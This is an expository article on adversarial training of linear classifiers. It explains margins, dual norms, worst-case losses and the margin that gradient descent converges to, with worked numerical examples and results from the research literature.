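# Implicit bias of adversarial training in linear models: which margin gradient descent selects on a worst-case loss

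## Linear classifiers, margins and gradient descent without perturbations

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when someone changes the input slightly to fool it. A classifier sorts inputs, such as images, into classes. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's numerical weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on a collection of labelled examples. Ordinary or "clean" training computes the loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training first moves each example, within a fixed distance, to where the current classifier does worst, and then reduces the loss there.

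Often, many different weight settings push the loss towards zero, so the resulting classifier depends on the training algorithm. Researchers call the algorithm's systematic tendency towards certain solutions its implicit bias. The theory of this bias is fairly complete for linear classifiers. It began with clean training, where gradient descent converges towards one particular classifier for geometric reasons, and the results on adversarial training build on that case.

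### Linear classifiers and their losses

A linear classifier multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an input $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and predicts the sign of the sum, $\mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is the weight vector. The label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The inputs with $w \cdot x = 0$ form the decision boundary, which is a line through the origin in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The product $y\, w \cdot x$ is the example's score, which is positive exactly when the classifier is right. Doubling $w$ doubles every score but does not change any prediction, so classification depends only on the direction $w / \|w\|_2$.

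Training adds up a loss over the $n$ examples,

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i\, w \cdot x_i).$$

Most of the theory uses either the exponential loss $\ell(u) = e^{-u}$ or the logistic loss $\ell(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u})$. Both are positive and decrease as the score $u$ rises, and they are nearly equal when $u$ is large.

The data are linearly separable if some $w$ gives every example a positive score. Such a $w$ exists for any labelling whenever the inputs are linearly independent, as they typically are when there are more features than examples.

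### Norms, duals and the margin

The distance from an example to the boundary depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_p$ norm of a vector is $\|v\|_p = (\sum_j |v_j|^p)^{1/p}$. With $p = 2$ this is Euclidean length, with $p = 1$ it is the sum of the absolute values, and in the limiting case $\ell_\infty$ it is the largest absolute value. An $\ell_\infty$ limit on changes to an image lets every pixel change by the full amount at once, whereas under an $\ell_2$ limit a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

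Each norm $\ell_q$ has a dual $\ell_p$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The dual norm $\|w\|_p$ is the most that a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_q \le 1$ can add to $w \cdot x$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The norms $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ are dual to each other. If each coordinate of $x$ can change by at most 1, $w \cdot x$ increases most when every coordinate moves by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds $\sum_j |w_j|$.

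Distance to the boundary follows at once. To reach the boundary from $x$, a perturbation has to change $w \cdot x$ by $|w \cdot x|$, and each unit of $\ell_q$ size buys a change of at most $\|w\|_p$. The $\ell_q$ distance is therefore $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|_p$. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, define the $\ell_q$ margin of a weight vector as the distance to its nearest example, counted as negative if that example is on the wrong side. The best value any linear classifier can reach is

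$$\gamma_q = \max_{w \neq 0}\ \min_i \frac{y_i\, w \cdot x_i}{\|w\|_p}.$$

The boundary with the largest margin depends on the norm used to measure distance, even with only two points in the plane. An example at $(2, 1)$ with label $+1$ and one at $(-2, -1)$ with label $-1$ both have the score $2w_1 + w_2$. For $\ell_2$, the margin is the radius of the largest equal circles that fit around the points without crossing the boundary. The circles are largest when the boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the points, so $w$ points along $(2, 1)$. For $\ell_\infty$, the circles become squares with sides parallel to the axes, which are largest when the boundary is the vertical axis and $w$ points along $(1, 0)$. For $\ell_1$, they become diamonds, which are largest when $w$ points along $(1, 1)$.

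| Direction of $w$ | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin | $\ell_1$ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$ | **2.24** | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 2.12 | 1.5 | **3** |

All three directions classify both training points correctly. They differ in which disturbances they survive.

### Why the clean loss has no minimiser

Suppose $u$ separates the data. If we scale $u$ by $s$, every score scales by $s$ too, and the loss tends to zero as $s$ grows. The loss is a sum of positive terms at every finite $w$, so its greatest lower bound is zero, but no weight vector attains it.

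Gradient descent repeats the step $w(t+1) = w(t) - \eta \nabla L(w(t))$ with a step size $\eta$. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that on separable data these steps drive the loss to zero if $\eta$ is small enough. The inner product of the separator $u$ with the gradient is $\sum_i \ell'(y_i\, w \cdot x_i)\, y_i\, u \cdot x_i$. Every term is negative, because the loss slopes downwards and $u$ gives every example a positive score, so the gradient is not zero at any finite $w$. But with a small enough step size, gradient descent on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero, so the length of $w$ must grow without limit. Every score grows with it, and the loss goes to zero.

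The weights therefore have no limit, but they can still converge in direction, meaning that $w(t)/\|w(t)\|$ approaches a fixed vector while $w(t)$ diverges. Minimizing the loss does not determine this vector, because any weight vector that separates the data can bring the loss toward zero by growing longer without changing direction. In the two-point example, this is true of every $w$ with $2w_1 + w_2 > 0$, which is half of all directions.

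### Gradient descent and the Euclidean margin

It does turn. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers linearly separable data, any starting point, any sufficiently small constant step size, and any smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, the logistic loss included. Under these conditions

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector, in Euclidean length, that gives every training example a score of at least 1. This is the hard-margin support vector machine, a classical method that maximises the $\ell_2$ margin explicitly. The vector $\hat{w}$ has length $1/\gamma_2$ and points in the direction of the largest $\ell_2$ margin. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log\log t$, and for almost all data sets it stays bounded, so $\hat{w} \log t$ eventually swamps it. Nothing in the loss mentions a margin or a norm.

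The reason is easiest to follow with the exponential loss, for which the step direction is

$$-\nabla L(w) = \sum_i e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\; y_i x_i.$$

Each example adds a multiple of $y_i x_i$ to the gradient descent step, and that multiple falls exponentially with the example's score. As $w$ gets longer, the scores and the gaps between them grow. Soudry and colleagues illustrate their theorem on a data set whose nearest points are $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ with label $+1$, and their mirror images with label $-1$. When $w = (10, 0)$, the first point has score 5 and the second has score 15, so the first point's multiple is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as large. The step goes almost exactly along $(0.5, 1.5)$, raising the second weight three times as fast as the first. The boundary turns away from the nearer point until the two points are equally far from it, which happens when $w$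 lies along $(1, 1)$. The margin there is $\sqrt{2}$, the largest possible for these data.

In the general case, if the direction of $w(t)$ converges to some $w_\infty$, then in the long run only the support vectors, the examples nearest to the boundary of $w_\infty$, contribute noticeably to the gradient. The starting point becomes negligible as $w$ grows, so $w_\infty$ must be a sum of support vectors $y_i x_i with non-negative coefficients. We can rescale $w_\infty$ so that the support vectors have score exactly 1 and all other examples score more. It then satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, of the support vector machine problem. That problem is convex with a unique solution, so the rescaled $w_\infty$ equals $\hat{w}$. The full proof also inserts the expected form of $w(t)$ into the update and bounds the remainder to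 show that the direction converges.

The same argument explains the logarithmic growth. Once $w$ is roughly $g\hat{w}$ for some number $g$, the support vectors have score $g$ and each step lengthens $w$ by an amount proportional to $e^{-g}$, so $g$ grows like $\log t$.

This makes convergence very slow. For almost every data set, the distance between the current direction and its limit and the shortfall in the margin both shrink like $1/\log t$, while the loss falls like $1/t$. Halving the error in direction therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to about a million. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* confirms that the slow rate is tight for constant step sizes and obtains much faster rates with step sizes that grow rapidly.

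If the limiting classifier gets a held-out example wrong, the classifier becomes more confident in that mistake as $w$ lengthens, and the loss on held-out data rises like $\log t$ even if the number of mistakes is falling. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between the 50th and the 4000th pass through the data, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Someone who watched only the validation loss would have stopped early and kept a classifier that made more mistakes. The linear theorem does not cover such a network, so the experiment is at most suggestive.

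Even for linear models, the result depends on the tail of the loss and the treatment of the intercept. The tail matters because the argument needs the examples nearest the boundary to dominate the gradient. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied which tails lead to the $\ell_2$ maximum-margin direction, and polynomial tails do not. The intercept is the constant $b$ in $w \cdot x + b$ that lets a boundary miss the origin. It is usually handled by appending a 1 to every input and treating $b$ as one more weight. Gradient descent then maximises the margin in the enlarged space, which amounts to minimising $\|w\|_2^2 + b^2$. The standard support vector machine leaves $b$ out of the penalty, so the two methods can give different boundaries.

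### Other step norms, other margins

Gradient descent selects the Euclidean margin because its steps are measured in Euclidean length. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) makes this precise using steepest descent, a family of algorithms with one member for each norm. Steepest descent in the norm $\ell_r$ moves along the vector $v$ that minimises $\nabla L(w) \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|_r^2$. With $r = 2$ this is gradient descent, and with $r = 1$ it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative.

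For the exponential loss on separable data, with suitably bounded step sizes and any starting point, they proved that

$$\min_i \frac{y_i\, w(t) \cdot x_i}{\|w(t)\|_r}\ \longrightarrow\ \max_{\|w\|_r \le 1}\ \min_i\ y_i\, w \cdot x_i.$$

Dividing a score by the $\ell_r$ norm of the weights gives a distance in the dual norm, so coordinate descent maximises the $\ell_\infty$ margin. (Gunasekar and colleagues call this the maximum $\ell_1$ margin because they name margins after the norm of the weights.) In the two-point example, the gradient is always a negative multiple of $(2, 1)$, so gradient descent starting from zero moves along $(2, 1)$. Coordinate descent changes only the first weight, so it moves along $(1, 0)$. Steepest descent in $\ell_\infty$ changes both weights equally, so it moves along $(1, 1)$. These directions are the three rows of the table, and each algorithm finds the one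 with the largest margin in the norm dual to its own.

For very small steps the proof is short. Let $\gamma$ be the maximum on the right-hand side above and $u$ a vector that attains it. The inner product of $-\nabla L(w)$ with $u$ is at least $\gamma L(w)$, since each example contributes at least $\gamma$ times its own loss. This inner product is at most the dual norm $G$ of the gradient, so $G \ge \gamma L(w)$. Steepest descent moves the weights at speed $G$, measured in $\ell_r$, and reduces the loss at the rate $G^2$. Hence $-\log L$ rises at the rate $G^2 / L$, which is at least $\gamma G$, or $\gamma$ times the fastest rate at which the length of $w$ can grow. The smallest score is never below $-\log L$, because the loss contains the term $e^{-\text{smallest score}}$. In the long run, the smallest score divided by the length of $w$ is therefore at least $\gamma$, and by definition it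 can never be more.

This correspondence depends on the loss as well as the algorithm. With the squared loss, which has finite minimisers, Gunasekar and colleagues found that steepest descent in $\ell_{4/3}$ reached different solutions for different step sizes. The correspondence also fails for AdaGrad, a method that shrinks each weight's steps according to the gradients accumulated for that weight. On separable data these accumulated gradients stay finite, so the early steps have a lasting effect, and the limiting direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

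### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

A large margin on the training set does not by itself protect a classifier from someone trying to fool it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increased the model's loss the most, the error rate rose to 99%. They attributed this to high dimensionality, which lets many small changes, each aligned with the sign of its weight, add up to a large change in the score.

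Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the defence as a min-max problem. For a linear classifier, a finite training set, and perturbations of $\ell_q$ size at most $c$, the problem is

$$\min_w\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_q \le c}\ \ell\big(y_i\, w \cdot (x_i + \delta_i)\big).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the worst permitted version of each example for the current weights, and the outer minimisation is the training. The sum of these maxima is the worst-case loss, $c$ is the perturbation radius, and $c = 0$ gives clean training. An algorithm for the whole problem alternates between the two, computing the worst perturbations and then taking a gradient step on the perturbed examples as if they were ordinary data. Mądry and colleagues justify that step with Danskin's theorem, which says that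 under smoothness conditions the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid descent direction for the worst-case loss. Networks with kinks in their activation functions violate these conditions, but in their experiments the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

For neural networks the inner problem is hard, and in practice people solve it approximately. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues replaces the loss by its linear approximation around $x$ and jumps straight to the best point of the $\ell_\infty$ box:

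$$x + c\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the point back whenever it leaves the permitted region. It can be a much stronger attack than FGSM. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% of FGSM images and 45.8% of images from a 20-step PGD attack. They also found that networks trained only on FGSM examples with a large radius learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. This is partly because FGSM relies on the network being close to linear along the direction of its step, and networks are not very linear there. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

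For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a closed form for every $q$, and FGSM solves the $\ell_\infty$ problem exactly. The remaining question, raised by Li and colleagues, is whether adversarial training by gradient descent has an implicit bias of its own, and whether that bias helps to explain the robustness.

The two-point example shows why it is not obvious which direction adversarial training selects. Suppose the adversary can move each coordinate by up to $c = 1$. The directions $(2, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ all have an $\ell_\infty$ margin above 1, so each still classifies every perturbed training point correctly, and scaling up any of them sends the worst-case loss to zero. The choice matters on new data. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that the separator with the largest $\ell_2$ margin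 may make many errors on test points perturbed within $\ell_\infty$ boxes, where the separator with the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin might do better. Adversarial training by gradient descent combines perturbations in the loss, which favour $(1, 0)$, the direction that tolerates the largest $c$, with Euclidean steps, which favour $(2, 1)$, the direction found by clean training. Its limit could be either of these directions or another one that depends on $c$.

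## The worst-case loss and the radius at which its minimiser appears

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a closed form, so the min-max problem reduces to minimising a single convex function of the weights. Like the clean loss, this function has no minimiser at small radii. Once the radius exceeds $\gamma_q$, the largest $\ell_q$ margin any linear classifier can achieve, a finite minimiser appears, and adversarial training becomes a form of explicit regularisation.

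### The worst perturbation

The loss falls as the score rises, so the worst perturbation of an example is the one that lowers its score the most. By the definition of the dual norm, a perturbation of $\ell_q$ size at most $c$ can lower $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$ by $c\|w\|_p$ and no more. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$L_c(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i\, w \cdot x_i - c\|w\|_p\big).$$

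From here on the loss is an average over the examples instead of a sum, which does not change where it is smallest.

For the two most common norms, the worst perturbations are

$$\delta_i = -c\, y_i\, \frac{w}{\|w\|_2} \quad (\ell_2), \qquad\qquad \delta_i = -c\, y_i\, \mathrm{sign}(w) \quad (\ell_\infty).$$

The example at $(2, 1)$ with label $+1$ has a clean score of 5 under weights $w = (2, 1)$. With $c = 1$, the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation moves the example to $(1, 0)$, where the score is 2, a drop of $\|w\|_1 = 3$. The worst $\ell_2$ perturbation moves it to about $(1.11, 0.55)$ and lowers the score by $\|w\|_2 \approx 2.24$.

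The perturbation depends on the direction of $w$ and the label, but not on the example's position. All positive examples shift by one vector and all negative examples by its opposite, so the two classes move towards each other without changing shape. The signed examples $z_i = y_i x_i$ therefore all shift by the same vector.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves the formula for $\ell_2$ perturbations. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) extends it to any norm and any convex loss that satisfies a mild continuity condition. Even if the loss does not always decrease as the score increases, the worst perturbation changes $w \cdot x$ by exactly $c\|w\|_p$, in whichever direction gives the larger loss.

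The formula resembles a penalty on large weights, except that the norm is inside the loss. An ordinary penalty grows with the weights however well the classifier does, whereas this loss can still go to zero if the classifier's scores grow faster than $c\|w\|_p$.

### Why the algorithm descends this function

The gradient step of adversarial training holds the perturbed examples fixed, although they depend on $w$. Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues use to justify the step, explains why this is harmless. It applies to functions $\psi(w) = \max_\delta g(w, \delta)$, where $\delta$ ranges over a compact set and $g$ is continuous and differentiable in $w$. In the version that Charles and colleagues use, the subgradients of $\psi$ at $w$ are the gradients $\nabla_w g(w, \delta)$ at the maximising $\delta$ and all their weighted averages. If only one $\delta$ attains the maximum, $\nabla_w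 g(w, \delta)$ at that $\delta$ is the gradient of $\psi$ at $w$.

A subgradient of a convex function is the slope of a plane that touches the function's graph at a given point and never rises above it. When the loss $\ell$ is convex, as the exponential and logistic losses are, the part of the theorem that adversarial training needs can be proved directly. The perturbations that are worst for $w$ are also allowed for any other weights $v$, but they may not be the worst for $v$, so $L_c(v)$ is at least the loss of $v$ on the examples with those perturbations. With the perturbations held fixed, that loss is convex in $v$ and equals $L_c$ at $v = w$, so its tangent plane at $w$ never rises above $L_c$. The function $L_c$ is convex because it is an average of maxima of convex functions, so the slope of this plane, which is the gradient the algorithm uses, is a subgradient of $L_c$ at $w$. Adversarial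 training by gradient descent is therefore subgradient descent on $L_c$.

The function has kinks where several perturbations tie for worst. They all tie at the origin, where every weight is zero and no perturbation changes the score. For $\ell_q$ perturbations with $1 < q < \infty$, this is the only kink. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, there is also a kink wherever any weight is zero, because changing that feature then has no effect. For $\ell_1$ perturbations, the adversary puts the whole change into the feature with the largest absolute weight, so there is also a kink wherever two weights tie for largest.

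The curvature is also unbounded near the origin. For the logistic loss with $\ell_2$ perturbations, Charles and colleagues bound the second derivative for one example by $c/\|w\|_2 + (\|x\|_2 + c)^2$. With $c = 0.5$ and $\|x\|_2 = 1$, the bound is 2.75 when $w$ has length 1 and about 52 when it has length 0.01. A constant step size that is safe far from the origin may be too large close to it, so convergence proofs have to show that the weights stay away from the origin.

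### Two regimes

Li, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, the peer-reviewed version of their 2019 paper, describe how the worst-case loss changes at $\gamma_q$. They use the exponential loss, for which the effect of the perturbations is a common factor:

$$L_c(w) = e^{c\|w\|_p}\, L(w), \qquad \log L_c(w) = \log L(w) + c\|w\|_p.$$

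Here $L$ is the clean loss. On separable data, $\log L$ can fall without bound as the weight vector grows, while the second term rises in proportion to the vector's length. Whether a minimiser exists depends on which of the two changes faster.

To compare them, let $m(w)$ be the $\ell_q$ margin of $w$, so that the smallest clean score is $m(w)\|w\|_p$. The clean loss averages $n$ positive terms, of which the largest is $e^{-m(w)\|w\|_p}$. It therefore lies between $1/n$ times this term and the term itself, which gives

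$$\big(c - m(w)\big)\|w\|_p - \log n\ \le\ \log L_c(w)\ \le\ \big(c - m(w)\big)\|w\|_p.$$

When $c$ is below the threshold $\gamma_q$, the weights can grow along a direction whose margin is $\gamma_q$. The upper bound then tends to $-\infty$, so the worst-case loss tends to zero. As with the clean loss, no weight vector attains this infimum.

**Above the threshold ($c > \gamma_q$).** No direction has a margin above $\gamma_q$, so the lower bound is at least $(c - \gamma_q)\|w\|_p - \log n$. The loss therefore grows without limit as $\|w\|_p$ grows, and because it is continuous, it has a minimiser. Since $L_c(0) = 1$, the bound also implies that the minimiser's $\ell_p$ norm is at most $\log n / (c - \gamma_q)$.

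At $c = \gamma_q$, the lower bound shows that the loss is at least $1/n$. Whether some weight vector attains the infimum depends on the data.

The threshold is the perturbation radius below which the data remain linearly separable however the adversary perturbs them, and above which the adversary can make them inseparable.

Below the threshold, the worst-case loss still restricts the direction of $w$. Scaling up $w$ sends the loss to zero exactly when the $\ell_q$ margin of $w$ is above $c$. In the two-point example, with signed examples both at $(2, 1)$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the directions that meet this condition span 180 degrees at $c = 0$, about 117 degrees at $c = 1$ and about 8 degrees at $c = 1.9$. They narrow to $(1, 0)$ as $c$ approaches $\gamma_\infty = 2$, but there are infinitely many of them at any smaller radius.

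The same threshold applies to the logistic loss, although the logarithmic identity does not hold exactly. When the radius is below $\gamma_q$, all the worst-case scores can grow without limit. When it is above $\gamma_q$, at least one score falls without limit as the weights grow, so its loss diverges.

### A one-dimensional example

With a single weight, all norms agree and a calculation by hand shows every case. Take two examples whose signed values are 1 and 2. The largest margin is $\gamma = 1$, and for $w \ge 0$

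$$L_c(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(e^{(c-1)w} + e^{(c-2)w}\big).$$

Negative weights misclassify both examples and give a loss above 1, so we can ignore them.

At $c = 0.5$ both exponents are negative and the loss falls towards zero as $w$ grows. At $c = 1$ the first term stays at 1, so the loss falls towards $1/2$ without reaching it. At $c = 1.25$ the first term grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^w = 3$, so the minimiser is $w = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. For any $c$ between 1 and 1.5 the same calculation gives

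$$\hat{w}(c) = \ln \frac{2 - c}{c - 1},$$

which falls from infinity to zero as $c$ rises across this range. From $c = 1.5$ onwards the minimiser is zero.

| Radius $c$ | Minimiser $\hat{w}$ | Infimum of worst-case loss | Clean loss at $\hat{w}$ | $c$ × clean loss at $\hat{w}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | none | 0.5 | – | – |
| 1.1 | 2.197 | 0.692 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| 1.25 | 1.099 | 0.877 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
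| 1.4 | 0.405 | 0.980 | 0.556 | 0.778 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

At $c = 1.25$ the adversary can shift the signed examples to $-0.25$ and $0.75$, and no single weight classifies both correctly. The minimiser balances the lower loss on the second example against the unavoidable mistake on the first, and it still classifies both clean examples correctly.

The solution becomes zero at a second threshold. Close to the origin, $L_c(w)$ is approximately $1 - \bar{z} \cdot w + c\|w\|_p$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average signed example. Moving away from zero can reduce this only if $c$ is below $\|\bar{z}\|_q$, which is 1.5 here. In general $\|\bar{z}\|_q$ is at least $\gamma_q$. In the two-point example both equal 2 for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, so the solution is zero as soon as $c$ exceeds 2. Training with too large a radius can therefore produce a classifier whose weights are all zero, even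 on separable data.

Li and colleagues also state that the minimiser above the threshold is unique. This is correct for $1 < q < \infty$, where the norm is curved enough to rule out ties, but it can fail for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. If we duplicate the one feature, so that the signed examples are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, then at $c = 1.25$ every pair of non-negative weights that sums to $\ln 3$ minimises the worst-case loss.

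### The equivalent penalty

The finite minimiser also solves an ordinary regularised problem. Since the logarithm is increasing, $\hat{w}$ minimises $\log L(w) + c\|w\|_p$. The first-order condition for this, multiplied through by the positive number $L(\hat{w})$, is

$$0 \in \nabla L(\hat{w}) + c\,L(\hat{w})\; \partial\|\hat{w}\|_p,$$

where $\partial\|\hat{w}\|_p$ is the set of subgradients of the norm. This is also the first-order condition for minimising

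$$L(w) + \lambda\|w\|_p, \qquad \lambda = c\,L(\hat{w}),$$

with $\lambda$ held constant. That problem is convex, so the condition is sufficient and $\hat{w}$ solves it. The penalty weight is the radius times the clean loss at the solution. In the example with $c = 1.25$ it is $1.25 \times 2/9 \approx 0.278$.

In their appendix, Li and colleagues give the weight as $c$ times the worst-case loss at the solution. This appears to be a slip, because the weight in the example would then be 1.10 and the penalised clean loss would have its minimum at about 0.19 instead of 1.10.

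Conversely, if $w_\lambda$ minimises the clean loss plus $\lambda\|w\|_p$, the same condition shows that it minimises the worst-case loss at radius $\lambda / L(w_\lambda)$. This radius can never be below $\gamma_q$, because no minimiser exists there. As the penalty weight shrinks to zero, $w_\lambda$ grows without limit and the matching radius falls to $\gamma_q$ rather than to zero. The table shows this pattern, with penalty weights near zero for radii just above 1. Viewing adversarial training as a norm penalty is therefore accurate only at radii above $\gamma_q$.

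Even there, the penalty weight depends on the solution, so one must solve the problem to find the weight that corresponds to $c$. For the logistic loss, the minimiser of the worst-case loss solves a penalised problem in which every score is first reduced by the constant $c\|\hat{w}\|_p$. This adjustment is needed because subtracting the same constant from every score does not multiply every example's logistic loss by the same factor.

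### Support vector machines with a shared budget

An older result links robustness and regularisation more directly, but for a different adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - u)$, which is zero for scores above 1 and rises linearly below that. Their adversary has one budget $c$ for the whole training set, so a larger change to one example leaves less for the others. If the data are not separable, then for every weight vector $w$ and intercept $b$

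$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_q \le c}\ \sum_{i} \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i + \delta_i) + b)\big) = c\|w\|_p + \sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the objective of a support vector machine with a norm penalty, and here the penalty weight is simply $c$.

The proof relies on the linear part of the hinge loss. On inseparable data, every classifier gets some example wrong, and the adversary can use the whole budget on that example to raise its loss by $c\|w\|_p$. Splitting the budget among several examples cannot raise the total loss by more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls.

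The equality can fail on separable data. With signed examples 1 and 2, $w = 10$, no intercept and a total budget of 0.5, the adversary can lower the smaller score from 10 to 5. The hinge loss stays at zero, but the penalised objective is 5, so the norm penalty is only an upper bound on how much the adversary can increase the loss.

Adversarial training gives each example its own budget. Xu and colleagues regard such separate budgets as too conservative for noise, because $n$ examples with budgets of $c$ each can move by a total of $nc$, and the implied penalty weight can be as large as that total. They cite earlier experiments in which ordinary regularised classifiers often outperformed classifiers trained with separate budgets under neutral noise. Their objection is weaker when an adversary can attack every input independently. Li and colleagues also stress that the regularised problems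 in this earlier work always have finite minimisers, whereas the worst-case loss has one only when the radius is large enough.

### The contrast with squared loss

In linear regression a minimiser exists at every positive radius. A perturbation can always push a prediction further from its target, so Ribeiro and colleagues obtain the worst-case squared loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (|y_i - w \cdot x_i| + c\|w\|_p)^2$. Even a perfect fit has loss $c^2\|w\|_p^2$, which longer weights cannot remove. When there are more features than examples and the examples are linearly independent, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. The one with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm minimises the worst-case loss at every radius up to a positive threshold, and at no radius beyond it. With one example $x$ of Euclidean length 1, target 1 and $\ell_2$ perturbations, the best weight vector is $ax$ for some number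 $a$, and the loss is the square of $|1 - a| + c|a|$. Its minimum is at $a = 1$ for every $c$ below 1 and jumps to $a = 0$ once $c$ exceeds 1. In experiments with 60 examples and 200 random features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw a similarly abrupt change from an exact fit to a positive training error at the threshold their theorem predicts. Ridge regression and the lasso, which add a squared $\ell_2$ penalty and an $\ell_1$ penalty to the squared loss, approach an exact fit only as the penalty weight goes to zero. With more than one example, there is usually a range of radii at which the minimiser is neither an exact fit nor zero. For labels of $\pm 1$, zero becomes the minimiser at $c = \|\bar{z}\|_q$, the same radius as in classification. Below its first threshold, the regression loss has a minimiser that does not change with the radius, while the classification loss below $\gamma_q$ has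 no minimiser and leaves a range of directions possible.

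## The margin that gradient descent selects

When the radius $c$ is below $\gamma_q$, infinitely many directions send the worst-case loss to zero. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the one with the largest Euclidean margin on the perturbed data. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, clean training finds the same direction. With other perturbations, the direction usually depends on the radius. At $c = 0$ it is the $\ell_2$ maximum-margin direction, and it moves towards the $\ell_q$ one as $c$ approaches $\gamma_q$.

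### The direction theorem

The robust margin is the largest worst-case score that a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 can achieve on all the training points at once:

$$\gamma_{2,q}(c) = \max_{\|w\|_2 = 1}\ \min_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_q \le c}\ y_i\, w \cdot (x_i + \delta_i) = \max_{\|w\|_2 = 1} \Big( \min_i\, w \cdot z_i - c\|w\|_p \Big),$$

where the $z_i$ are the signed examples and $c\|w\|_p$ is the drop in score from the worst perturbation. The subscript 2 refers to the norm that fixes the length of $w$, and the $q$ refers to the perturbations. The robust margin is positive exactly when $c < \gamma_q$. The unit vector that attains it is the robust max-margin direction, $u_{2,q}(c)$.

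Geometrically, we can replace each training point by the whole $\ell_q$ ball of radius $c$ around it and give every point of the ball the same label. The vector $u_{2,q}(c)$ is the hard-margin support vector machine for this infinite data set. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations in the plane, the balls are squares that extend by $c$ in each direction. The best boundary is the one whose Euclidean distance to the nearest square is largest, and that distance is $\gamma_{2,\infty}(c)$. (The main text of Li and colleagues' paper prints the balls with the norm $\ell_p$, which is a misprint for $\ell_q$.)

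The theorem states that for $c < \gamma_q$

$$\frac{w(t)}{\|w(t)\|_2}\ \longrightarrow\ u_{2,q}(c).$$

The result covers the exponential loss, $1 < q < \infty$, examples of Euclidean length at most 1, weights that start at zero, and a sufficiently small step size. The proof adapts the margin argument for steepest descent to the worst-case loss. The Euclidean norm in the result comes from gradient descent's Euclidean steps, and an optimiser with a different step norm selects a different margin.

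This range of $q$ leaves out $\ell_\infty$, the norm that practitioners use most. The theorem's limit on the step size involves a power of the dimension that grows without bound as $q$ goes to infinity, so the permitted step shrinks to zero. For $\ell_\infty$, Li and colleagues instead smooth the $\ell_1$ norm, replacing each $|w_j|$ by $\sqrt{w_j^2 + \lambda}$ with a small positive $\lambda$. They prove a corresponding result for the smoothed loss, whose robust max-margin direction approaches $u_{2,\infty}(c)$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero, but this is a slightly different training problem. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved convergence to $u_{2,\infty}(c)$ for the logistic loss with unsmoothed $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and any constant step size.

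### The robust support vector machine and the mixed norm

The same direction solves two other problems, which make it easier to compute and to interpret. The robust support vector machine looks for the shortest weight vector whose worst-case scores are all at least 1:

$$\min_w\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot z_i \ge 1 + c\|w\|_p \ \text{ for all } i.$$

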